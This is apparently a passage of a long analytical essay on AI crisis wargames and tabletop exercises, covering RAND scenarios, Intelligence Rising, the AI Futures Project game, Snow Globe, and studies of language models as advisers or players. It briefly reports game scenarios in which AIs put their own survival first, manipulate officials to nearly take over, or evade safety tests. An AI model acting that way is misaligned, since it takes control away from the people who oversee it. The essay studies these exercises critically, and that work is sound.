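The second turn of the European exercises described earlier was especially well designed. In the first turn, criminals are misusing a model called FlowGPT, and the Cabinet has some leverage over its developer because the state has funded the company. In the second, a competitor releases an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards and publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. Any agreement the Cabinet has made with FlowGPT's developer is now much less useful. Players who had relied on one company's cooperation could see how quickly that solution might stop working.

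The European officials also had to decide whether they were in a crisis. In "Robot Insurgency", the 26 deaths make the crisis clear from the start. But a wave of AI-enabled cybercrime builds up gradually, and Shamir and colleagues found that players spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. The Cabinets had no trustworthy way to measure the model's risks themselves, so they had to rely on its developer's account. Players suggested using public funding and government contracts to get more information from developers. They preferred giving specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations over issuing a general public warning, and they were unsure whether to share intelligence only with close allies or also with possible adversaries.

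Side by side, the exercises show a pattern:

| Exercise | Runs | What the scenario takes away from the players | A leading request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Knowledge of who made the attack | Rapid analysis and attribution |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | A way to check claims about AGI | The capacity to judge technical claims |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Warning that a new virus is spreading | Biological surveillance and early warning |
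| European exercises | 3 | A trustworthy measure of the model's risks | Independent capacity to evaluate AI |

Players tend to ask for whatever the designers withheld. Their requests may still be right, since a gap that stops experienced officials from acting is probably worth closing. But if the designers had given the committee perfect attribution and broken telephones, the report would have focused on telephones instead, so a government can't tell from a single scenario which gap to close first.

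Agreement between different scenarios is better evidence. In three of these four scenarios, players wanted their government to be able to assess an AI system without depending on the company that built it, and they wanted this in Europe as well as in Washington. The evidence would be stronger still if people with no connection to RAND ran an exercise using another method and got the same result.

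### Four teams in a race

In Intelligence Rising, players can create problems for each other. The game began in 2017 as free role-play, and researchers gave it rules from 2019. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge says on its project page, *Intelligence Rising*, that the game is meant to let decision-makers test their assumptions and get a stronger sense of what the gradual development of AI could mean. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

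Most games had eight to twelve players in four teams. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years and works as follows:

1. The teams negotiate, openly or in private.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can describe in any words it likes, and divides its research effort among possible AI advances. A "technology tree" shows which advances depend on which others.
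3. All the teams commit to their plans before seeing anyone else's. They may keep either their policy actions or their research secret.
4. The facilitator, who is also the adjudicator, decides what happens. The decision draws on each team's budget and its scores for military, cyber and "soft" (diplomatic and cultural) power, and often on a roll of the dice.
5. New AI products create problems, such as disinformation or unemployment. If nobody deals with them, a score for global stability falls.

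Suppose the players for China discover through espionage that Alphabet is close to building the most powerful AI in the game. They may join Tencent in a cyber operation to steal the research, and if it succeeds, both sides could have the same dangerous technology in the final turn. Designers don't have to script this event, because it follows from what the teams want and what they know about each other. This is the main advantage over the committee design, in which participants have no reason to deceive each other.

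The facilitators saw similar behaviour across games. Companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners near the end. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) described the same behaviour, along with governments that fear falling behind and turn to force. Stability could drop from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, even before the most advanced AI arrived. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated.

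Good endings mostly came after early cooperation, or after a pause before the most advanced systems existed. In almost every game, the facilitators offered a team that had such a system the option to delay deployment. No team ever delayed because of safety concerns, even though many players had a background in AI safety. However, a player who deploys a dangerous AI risks only losing a game, and the game's victory conditions give teams reasons to deploy.

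### What the rules put in

Some of the patterns in Intelligence Rising come from its rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that companies usually outpaced governments, but that they designed the game to produce this result unless governments acted early. They made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, to challenge players' assumptions, and later found that real progress had been closer to the game's pace. An American team that wants to nationalise a company must pass extra tests, such as a dice roll for opposition in Congress, which helps explain why nationalisation succeeded more easily in China.

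The game is still useful for showing what people do when the assumptions in its rules hold. If governments really are slow and companies fast, it is worth knowing that players in government roles spent their turns on older problems, such as misinformation, while companies were already working on automating most jobs. But the game can't be evidence that companies will outpace governments, because its rules assume they will.

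The facilitators' memories are another weak point. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form describing each game afterward, but did so for 17 of the 43 games. For the study, three facilitators each reread their own forms and wrote answers to three questions about what they had learned. They then sorted the answers into groups in a session led by a colleague who had not run any games. The same three people had designed the game, ruled on its moves and helped write the paper. They had also been comparing experiences for years, so their agreement is not independent evidence. They acknowledge much of this, but they report most of their findings as happening "often" or "usually", without counts.

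Some conclusions depend heavily on who played. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often concerned about AI risk. Half of the other 38 were for university courses, student groups or other training programmes, and four were for AI companies. The list of clients has no category for governments. Twenty-one games took place in the UK, seven in the United States, one in Singapore and none in China.

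The facilitators report that the Chinese government, played mostly by British, American and European participants, tended to take AI safety at least as seriously as the American government did. They also say they have become more accepting of the idea that China might "win" the race. But they noticed that these players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that players who felt confident were not always accurate. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

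### Someone has to play the AI

In Intelligence Rising, teams build AI and then use it, while in the AI Futures Project's exercise a player takes the role of the AI. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI alongside about a dozen people, including players in the roles of US president and chief of staff and one man who represented everybody working on AI safety. A facilitator from the project led the game. Each round lasted thirty minutes and covered a few months, during which AI abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

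Adler began by rolling dice for the AI's values, which produced an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. The possible goals include good ones, bad ones and mixtures, because the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make an AI's goals turn out as intended. A scripted villain would be easier to run, but the other players would know from the start that they should switch it off.

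The dice also limit what the results can mean. If *g* stands for one possible set of goals, then

P(people keep control) = Σ P(*g*) × P(people keep control | *g*),

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. Players can teach the organisers something about the second factor, which is how people cope with an AI of a given kind. The organisers set the first factor when they write the list. If they add more hostile goals, humanity will lose more games, without anyone having learned anything about AI.

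People also find it difficult to play an AI that is cleverer than any person. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would have thought of better plans. The game may compensate by giving the AI abilities that the player lacks, especially persuasion. A participant in another session saw AIs nearly take over early on just by advising everyone important and exploiting their quarrels, but doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive.

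One player may have to represent many AIs. In that session, copies of a model could have different instructions and conflict with each other. A handful of groups controlled about 90% of the world's AI computing power, so the organisers thought it reasonable to focus on them and treat the rest as minor characters. Another commenter expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, and events in such a world might well go differently.

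### A cautious America and a cautious China

The same participant had played two versions of the game. In one, the US government was much more cautious and competent than the organisers expect it to be and led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the cautious and competent one and was determined to prevent both a catastrophe and American dominance through AI, but the AIs won easily.

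The participant attributed the difference to what each country could do without a deal. If talks fail, the United States carries on and probably wins the race, at some risk of losing control to an AI. China therefore has good reason to accept almost any pause that guarantees it a share of the benefits. China has less computing power and fewer allies, so when it proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government that doesn't fear the technology. In the game, even Brazil would not support China's proposal, for fear of offending Washington. China also had little time, because play began about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's director, thought the players for China could have been bolder, and he wanted to try the scenario again.

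The bargaining argument is plausible, but the two games do little to confirm it. Each version was played only once, with the AI's goals drawn anew. In the China game, the AI wanted power but respected some ethical limits, and the companies' safety tests missed this because they mostly checked for flagrant misbehaviour. A friendlier AI might have let China's players win with the same diplomacy. To test whether it matters which country is cautious, the organisers would have to keep the AI's goals fixed, swap the two governments and play many times.

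A game can still turn up ideas that people can later check without it. In the China game, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan even more important because it makes most of the advanced chips. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows why. If Taiwan's factories add 3% to the world's computing power every month and two thirds of the existing computers are then destroyed, the same monthly output adds 9% to what is left. An attack meant to slow the race would therefore make Taiwan a more tempting target.

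### The game master's afternoon

When one facilitator leads the game and rules on the moves, players often call that person the game master. The job is demanding. In Intelligence Rising, four teams with two policy actions each can produce eight actions in a turn, on top of four research plans. Any two of the eight actions may affect each other, so the facilitator has 28 pairs to consider, and some of the actions are secret. The facilitator also needs to know about AI research, business and international relations, and has to announce a result while everyone waits. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it harder to keep track of events in online games, where teams were talking in several video calls at once.

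Facilitators also ruled differently from one another, for example on nationalisation and on whether an advanced AI was safe. Dice and score sheets make rulings faster and more consistent, but someone still has to set the difficulty of each roll. An ingenious plan may get a cursory answer because the game master has only two minutes to judge it, and players who notice this may stick to plans that are easy to judge.

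A player who took part in the AI Futures game and a shorter one complained that in both, the success of creative strategies depended on whatever quick decision the game master had time to make. The AI Futures game lasted more than six hours and the other an hour and a half, but the player thought they were about equally instructive. The short game was an early test in Berkeley with around forty players, who could announce almost any move because nothing limited their money or computing power. The three players representing the public attempted something like a coup against the US government, and the game ended without anyone deciding whether it had worked.

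RAND's committee exercises avoid the problem because nobody has to make rulings. That's one reason RAND can repeat them so often and with such busy people. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures game take more time and effort, and the consequences they add are only as good as the game master's judgement.

### Questions and gaps, not predictions

RAND's organisers answer most of these criticisms by saying that the exercises are meant to identify the decisions, capabilities and playbooks a crisis might require. The goal, Girven says, "is not prediction but preparedness". Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching tool, and are studying its effect on players separately with surveys and interviews.

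This approach works well for finding gaps. Only one group needed to notice that the telephones might be compromised, and it doesn't matter whether that group was typical or how likely the scenario was. Small changes between runs do no harm and may help the next group notice something new. The organisers can invite whoever is likely to have ideas.

But a plan that a player asks for may already exist. The player may be a junior analyst, or a former official whose knowledge is out of date, and two hours is too short to look anything up. After the exercise, organisers could take the list of requests to the responsible agencies and ask whether each item exists, who has it, and whether that person would be in the meeting. If an item exists but nobody in the room has heard of it, that is also a gap, though a much easier one to close.

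The organisers' own conclusions also go beyond finding gaps. Shenk and colleagues pass on a ranking with biological surveillance at the top. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments consider early how they might nationalise AI companies, partly because of how their games went. Such advice relies on a prediction of what would happen if a government followed it, so the doubts about players, rules and facilitators' memories fully apply.

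Organisers can't control what readers make of a dramatic scenario either. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, criticises news coverage of the AI companies' rehearsals for treating the scenario as evidence of the threat. In his view, people have argued about cybersecurity in the same way for thirty years, taking the fact that serious people are worried as proof that there is something to worry about. Readers could easily treat the deaths in "Robot Insurgency" as evidence too, although RAND invented them to start a discussion.

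Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again and give some players what earlier ones asked for, such as rapid attribution or better protected infrastructure. Players may also get draft playbooks to criticise. The new runs could test whether the requested capabilities help. If committees that know who attacked still can't agree on a response, attribution is worth less than the first four groups believed, and the money might do more good elsewhere. The comparison would only work, though, if RAND stopped improving the scenario between runs.

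## AI that prepares the exercise and advises the players

An exercise with human experts needs written briefings, role sheets and injects, and the players have little time to look things up. Language models can write some of these materials and look up some of the information, while people still make every decision.

### Drafting scenarios, role sheets and injects

Organisers who ask a model for "a tabletop exercise about a rogue AI" will probably get a generic story. They do better to hand over what a human colleague would need. For the Friday exercise, the work could divide like this:

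| | Organisers supply | The model returns | A person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scenario** | The clause to test, the company's response plan, the length of each turn | A page on the situation at 6.40 on Friday, and a hidden timeline of what the model really did | Whether the events are technically possible, and whether the laws are real |
| **Role sheets** | Each player's job title, knowledge, aims and authority | Half a page for each player | Whether two sheets contradict each other, or one reveals another player's secret |
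| **Injects** | The timeline, the decision each inject should force, and who receives it | Emails, log extracts and news reports | Whether each inject still makes sense after an unexpected decision, and whether it gives away the answer |

The timeline needs the most care. Without one, a model may write a Saturday email that mentions proof the company won't have until Tuesday. One way to catch such errors is to read the whole packet once for each player, in the order that player will receive it.

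An expert needs to check the legal details in any scenario a model drafts. A model could easily use New York's 72-hour deadline in a scenario where the EU's five-day deadline applies, and the players would then rehearse the wrong rule. Like the people who wrote the response plan, a model that has read it may suggest only emergencies the plan covers. Organisers can ask the model for twenty ways the plan could fail and choose the most awkward ones themselves.

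For *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (*Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation*, 20 April 2026), Meerveld and colleagues had wargaming experts compare texts by people and by a language model for tasks from several phases of a wargame. On every task that allowed a comparison, the model's texts matched or surpassed the human ones, even with minimal training. Meerveld and colleagues still consider it dangerous to let models make the decisions, but recommend them as support where wargaming experts are scarce.

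This is good evidence that a model can produce a usable first draft. But an inject that reads well can still fail during the exercise, for instance because the players solve it in thirty seconds. The result also comes from military wargames, and a model has far less history to draw on for AI crises.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled wargame on 28 November 2025, using AI to help with scenarios, rules and advice to players. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the AI taught the rules well but was weak at applying them accurately. It followed the rules significantly better when staff supplied them in a structured format, though the centre gives no figures. For an AI crisis exercise, this suggests giving the model numbered rules and a table of events instead of several pages of prose.

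### A simulator behind the chat window

In some military games, a program can calculate the result of a move, and a language model only has to prepare the input. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has connected language models to AFSIM, a program that defence analysts use to simulate weapons and battles. Normally an analyst writes down how each side's forces should behave, turns this into code, runs AFSIM and studies the output. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes a test in which a language model did the analyst's work. APL hopes to cut the time it takes to plan and run a wargame from months to a few days, and has already set up a new scenario in under two weeks.

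The laboratory announced a dedicated wargaming centre, GenWar Lab, in October 2025. In its simulation tool, as Johns Hopkins APL (2025) explains, players describe their moves in ordinary language:

1. A team asks for suggestions, or types a plan of its own.
2. The language model translates the plan into instructions for AFSIM.
3. AFSIM calculates the result from models of the physics.
4. The team reads the result in the chat window, and can go back and try something else.

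Results arrive within about a minute, according to *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, from the defence technology association AFCEA. Kelly Diaz, a manager at the lab, told AFCEA that studies lasting three to twelve months work at a very different level of detail. Diaz thinks the quick results are useful because they give people in a discussion something more concrete to discuss.

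This arrangement limits the damage a language model can do, because persuasive writing can't change a missile's range. But the model can still mistranslate an order. If a player orders a ship to "shadow" a convoy and the model codes an attack, AFSIM will accurately simulate an attack the player didn't order. Players should therefore see the coded order in plain words before the simulation starts.

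Fewer parts of an AI crisis can be calculated. A simulator could estimate how fast stolen files leave a network, but someone still has to judge whether a minister will believe the company.

### How Snow Globe works

Snow Globe, the text-based system mentioned earlier, comes from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for the US intelligence agencies. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* describes the software's three kinds of component. "Players" state what they would do, "teams" combine several players' answers into one, and a "control" moderates and adjudicates. A text record called the history stores everything that has happened so far.

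A game with opposing players runs in a loop:

1. The control shows the players the history, beginning with the scenario.
2. Each player gets a persona and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?"
3. In a team, the members answer separately and a leader merges their answers.
4. The control collects all the plans and writes an account of what happens over the next month, or whatever period the turn represents.
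5. The control adds this account to the history, and the next turn begins.

In a simple tabletop exercise, the control presents the next inject without making a ruling. It can draft the scenario from a short request and suggest who should take part. After the exercise, it can answer questions about the record, such as whether anyone consulted a lawyer. Organisers can give players different histories. For example, the engineer on call may have read a log that the head of communications hasn't.

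A person can take over any of these jobs through a web page that shows the text the model would have received. Organisers set up an advisory staff by forming a team of AI members with a human leader. The members' personas affect their advice. In-Q-Tel found in tests that a "data scientist" was more likely to raise problems with training data, and a "lawyer" was more likely to mention legal compliance.

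One published example from 2024 shows a weakness of such advice. In the scenario, a company's chess robot has broken the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. Snow Globe's answer includes an apology, an investigation, a possible recall and better staff training. When employees complain that they learned about the accident online, it recommends open forums, press releases and more training. These ideas are sensible, but the advice doesn't make players choose between them or assign anyone to telephone the parents. A team that copied the list would sound prepared without having decided anything. Newer models can give more specific answers if players supply the company's plan and ask for names and deadlines.

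### Six players with AI assistants

In April 2025, the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation and In-Q-Tel used Snow Globe to find out how intelligence officers might work with an AI assistant. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, report on a game in which six people developed a strategy for a geopolitical crisis between invented countries. Each player chose an assistant from six personas:

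- the Pacifist, which prefers the least aggressive option;
- the Aggressor, which prefers the most aggressive one;
- the Tactician, which concentrates on immediate problems;
- the Strategist, which looks at long-term outcomes;
- the Detail Oriented assistant, which writes specific plans;
- the Big Picture assistant, which emphasises overall goals.

The players used their assistants to get oriented in the scenario, find facts, have concepts and events explained, compare courses of action, organise information, and write or polish recommendations. All six consulted their assistants often, and their requests changed as the game went on.

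In the survey afterwards, players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. All respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". Three-quarters said it had helped them or their team reach their goals, and the same share said it had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Half said it could handle ambiguous requests, and the rest were neutral.

Probably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number and 4.25 is 17 divided by 4. "Three-quarters" would then mean three people. Even if those four were a random sample of intelligence officers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 19% to 99%. No group played without assistants for comparison, and advice that seems accurate may be wrong. Only one player, who had much more experience writing prompts than the others, asked the assistant for its sources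 and reasoning.

The assistants ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with newer models long ago. Current models would probably give better advice, but the survey can't show how much better, or whether players would check the advice more carefully.

Organisers may learn more from the problems in an earlier trial. That trial used Mistral 7B, a small model whose knowledge ended in 2022, and some players became frustrated because they expected it to look up current events like a search engine. For the April game, the organisers added a user guide with sample requests. Brennan and colleagues also noticed that long answers overwhelmed or discouraged some players, even when the content was valuable. Reading a thousand-word answer during a forty-minute turn also leaves players less time for discussion.

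Brennan and colleagues regard a model's ability to make things up as a benefit in wargames, because it lets an assistant fill in the politics of a fictional country. That ability is a danger in an exercise about a real reporting law. Organisers can reduce the risk by giving the assistant the actual law and response plan, and by telling players which parts of the scenario are invented.

### Tutors and games for one

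*AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) uses the assistant as a tutor. The browser exercise adapts *Backdoors & Breaches*, a card game about responding to a cyberattack. The player must uncover four hidden stages of an attack by choosing procedures, such as examining a computer's memory. A procedure works if a twenty-sided die shows 11 or more. Language models act as the player's colleagues, and the tutor, C2D2, answers questions in a separate chat, using material from 77 web pages.

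The developers tell the AI teammates and the tutor to give as little help as possible at first. The teammates and tutor wait, then ask the player to explain a choice, then ask a more pointed question, then offer an analogy. If the player is still stuck, they help rule out false leads, narrow the search and reveal part of the solution. They give the full solution only at the end, or once the player has met the objectives. This approach would also suit an adviser in a policy exercise. If a lawyer asks whether the company must report the break-in, the adviser could first ask "When did you become aware of it?", since the players need to argue about that point.

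Anwar and Liu tried the system on four graduate students for about an hour each. On a five-point scale, the students' willingness to use it averaged 4.25, against 2.25 for the card version. But the students did not play the card version in the study, and Anwar and Liu asked them to imagine preparing alone for a job interview, while the card game needs a group and a facilitator. All four students answered all three quiz questions correctly, but they took no test beforehand, so the pilot can't show that they learned anything. It does show that one person can practise without a team.

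A free prototype goes further and puts a single player in an election crisis caused by misinformation. The player has a role, limited resources and secret objectives, and must keep the public's trust. A language model writes the story, controls the other characters and determines the consequences of each choice. Its makers, a small group who met in India in the summer of 2025, want to make such exercises available to people other than the officers, executives and officials who mostly take part in them now. They ask whether a solo game can reproduce the interaction between people and whether an AI should do the scoring, and they suggest combining the game with in-person sessions. A solo game seems most useful as practice before such a session, because its characters refuse to cooperate only for reasons the software generates.

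### When every team asks the same adviser

An adviser that helps each team may still make a series of exercises less informative. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency", only one group in four pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephones. Suppose that any group has a 25% chance of noticing this. If four groups think independently, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%.

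If all four groups adopt the advice of the same model, which has the same 25% chance of noticing and gives every group the same answer, the chance that any group notices stays at 25%, however often RAND repeats the exercise. Real teams would add ideas of their own, so the true figure should lie between 25% and the figure for independent groups. Agreement between the groups would also be weaker evidence, because four requests for the same playbook might come from one suggestion by the model.

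Research on creative work suggests that this effect is real but usually small. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that people who used AI produced more similar work. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts the difference at about a third of a standard deviation. The effect can be much larger in individual tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a toy-design task in which only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it.

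*Doom Researching* (2026) adds that de Rooij and Biskjaer found a stronger effect in tasks that restrict what an idea can be about. Crisis exercises may resemble these tasks more than they resemble free brainstorming, because every team gets the same facts and often the same list of options.

The best evidence on decisions is an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked participants which way they were leaning and then let some of them talk to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial view than against it, but the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected such advice to widen the gap.

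Some of this convergence is helpful. The advice made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, and an assistant can save players time by settling a disagreement about a law's contents. But the useful finding in RAND's "Two Moonshots" was that people who feared China and people who feared unsafe AI wanted different policies. A shared adviser might narrow that disagreement too, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between objective and subjective tasks. They studied individuals, though, and team discussion could strengthen or weaken the effect.

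Much depends on whether the AI supplies the ideas. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had native and non-native speakers of English write metaphors. They measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic, so a higher number means less variety:

| Writers | No AI | AI suggests the metaphor | AI only helps explain the writer's own metaphor |
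|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Variety fell when AI suggested the metaphors but hardly changed when people thought of their own. The non-native speakers' greater variety also nearly disappeared when AI supplied the ideas, though AI's effect on the gap between native and non-native speakers was not statistically significant. If AI supplies the ideas in an exercise, the organiser could similarly lose some of the benefit of inviting diplomats, engineers and police officers.

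Dong and Yakura also found that the texts were more alike when their comparison included the explanations that AI had helped to write, even where people had come up with the metaphors themselves. If an assistant writes up every team's recommendations, an analyst may see more agreement than there was, so the players' own notes would be a better record.

Simply banning the assistant until the team has nearly finished could lower the quality of the work. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 teams of three students a product-design task and varied when they could use a language model. Experts scored the results at 4.88 on average when teams had the model while collecting ideas, 4.52 when they had it while selecting and developing them, and 4.39 when they had no AI. Teams with early access had about 20 written ideas to choose from instead of four, but only 1.3 of these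 were their own, compared with 3.9 in teams without AI.

Huang and colleagues also found that late advice more often went into the final product without appearing in the team's chat, because only the member who asked for it could see it. In a crisis exercise, the chief lawyer might paste a paragraph from the AI into the company's decision without anyone else having questioned it. A standing warning against relying on the AI reduced copying but had no detectable effect on quality.

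Together, these experiments favour letting people think first and consult the AI before they commit themselves. Each player could write down a decision and a reason, and the team could then question the assistant on a screen that everyone can see. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this order. The researchers collected a human judgement and an AI judgement independently and asked a second person to decide when the two differed. This was more accurate in every dataset than showing people the AI's advice. Crisis decisions rarely have an answer to check against, but the facilitator could ask about any difference between the players' notes and the assistant's advice.

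Giving each team's assistant a different persona is a weaker remedy. In the trial before the CIA game, Brennan and colleagues were surprised by how similarly their "personalised" assistants behaved, and Mistral 7B often favoured negotiation even when that did not suit its persona. Larger models kept to their personas better. But Dong and Yakura had newer models write metaphors using personas with the backgrounds of their human writers, and every simulated set was less varied than every human set, including the one for which AI had suggested the ideas.

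AI can also increase variety. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people made significantly more unique guesses in groups that included AI agents than in groups without them. The agents made their own guesses as members of the group, which may leave people freer to try something else than if an adviser offered them a plan.

None of these experiments involved a crisis exercise. When RAND repeats its crisis exercise "Robot Insurgency", it could test for the effect by giving half the groups an AI assistant and comparing how much recommendations vary among those groups with how much they vary among the rest.

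## AI in the players' seats

A language model in a player's seat makes that player's decisions, whereas a model acting as an adviser leaves them to a person. Organisers usually resort to this because the right person is too busy, too senior or on the other side. In the wargame version of the Friday exercise, the hardest role to fill is the logistics firm's chief executive, because everyone in the building works for the AI company.

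### What the model needs to play a role

The organisers start with the persona, which should cover what the character wants, knows and may decide. "You run a logistics firm" is not detailed enough. The firm's chief executive needs a reason to be difficult, such as an insurer who has forbidden any admission that customer records are missing. The persona must also leave out facts that only the AI company has.

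The model has no memory between requests, so the software has to send it a record of the exercise so far at every turn. Organisers can send the whole record or a selection. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of models playing national leaders in nuclear crises, Payne (2026) let old events fade from the record but kept occasions when the opponent had gone far beyond its announced intentions, because people tend to remember betrayals.

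Next, the organisers decide what the model may do. If it can write any move, someone has to read every answer and judge which ones are equivalent. A menu makes answers easy to count but excludes moves the designer didn't think of. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by adding "None of the above" to a sample of multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. Eight models chose that option in 40 of 136 answers. Most of the alternatives they proposed were close to something on the menu, but all 14 on arms control were to cooperate under certain conditions, while the menu offered only cooperation or refusal.

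The last component is a procedure for reaching a decision. To simulate a team, one model can write the whole conversation, or separate copies can each play one member, as in Snow Globe. Payne's models each worked alone. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The opposing model followed the same steps without seeing what the first had chosen. This procedure gives researchers a written reason for every move, although that reason may leave out what actually influenced the model's answer.

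### Do models choose what people would choose?

For *Human vs. Machine*, first posted in March 2024, Lamparth and colleagues eventually recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a simulated crisis near Taiwan, where an American carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, the team set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, it planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, which happened whatever the team had advised. Teams could choose from 21 actions across the two moves.

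GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefings and descriptions of six imaginary players. For each move, the model wrote about a thousand words of discussion among those players and then listed the team's actions. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 such games for each setup and compared how often human and simulated teams chose each action. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 of the 21 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

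The weakest model therefore looked the most human by that count, which is a good reason not to rely on it. Finding no significant difference is also weak evidence of similarity, because with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the test could easily miss a gap of 15 percentage points. The count also treats all actions equally, though some matter much more than others. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels, which could start a war on its own.

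The simulated discussions were poor. Players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when prompted to disagree, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". The researchers also described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, and then as an aggressive sociopath. Neither description significantly changed the actions of any of the three models.

These models are long out of date, and even at the time the evidence was mixed. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in December 2023, using an adapted version of the same scenario. One committee consisted of people, and GPT-4 played the other. The people threatened force and launched cyberattacks, while GPT-4 mostly recommended talks and defensive measures. The human team playing China backed down against the human committee but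 attacked two Taiwanese island groups against GPT-4. This was one game, with Americans playing China, so it proves little about who handles a crisis better. Still, GPT-4 was more cautious than the people in this game, whereas Lamparth and colleagues had found that models could be more aggressive than experts.

Newer models have not settled the matter. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, on four simulations from university courses, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models received the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of students had received. In the first round, they chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each menu had three to six options, so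 random choices would match the students' between 17% and 33% of the time.

Part of that fall comes from the study's design, because the wildfire simulation, on which models and students agreed most, had only one round and so is missing from the second-round figures. The study also had no second group of students in each role to compare with the first. If two such groups would agree only a third of the time, a model that agrees with one of them that often is not a bad substitute. Because the study used students, its results are little evidence of how a model compares with an experienced minister.

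Solopova and colleagues also looked at the reasons the models gave. All six wrote mostly about stability, coordination and reducing risk, and seldom reasoned as an adversary would, which is a drawback for organisers who want a model to play the enemy.

### An AI plays Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game run by the National Security Institute in November 2025, in which fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, with a naval escort. The prompt listed Russia's priorities and gave each institution a weight, with Putin's regime at the top. It also set a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Events could shift the weights slightly.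 For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage of the boarding and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. The NATO players split between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument.

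The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found this mixture of legal claims, pressure and deniability realistic. But they thought the AI was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion, and one expert pointed out that people don't always associate the Kremlin with being logical and measured. Some participants felt the AI would have kept up the pressure whatever NATO did.

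It is unclear whether the model or the prompt made the simulated Russia cautious. The escalation penalty rewarded caution. The prompt gave Putin the most weight in a calculation but left out his temperament and appetite for risk, and it omitted Russia's military intelligence service. A better prompt or a newer model might have produced a less cautious Russia.

The AI also made factual mistakes. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime safety convention that does not provide for such zones, and it offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. The Latvian attaché caught the first error during play. A gamemaster had been checking the AI's moves, but only for obvious errors.

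An AI opponent is good enough to make NATO officials argue about a difficult choice if they take its moves seriously, as they did in this game. Using it to predict what Russia would do requires its moves to be accurate, which the game could not test. Wolfe acknowledges that checking the accuracy of an AI adversary is inherently difficult.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

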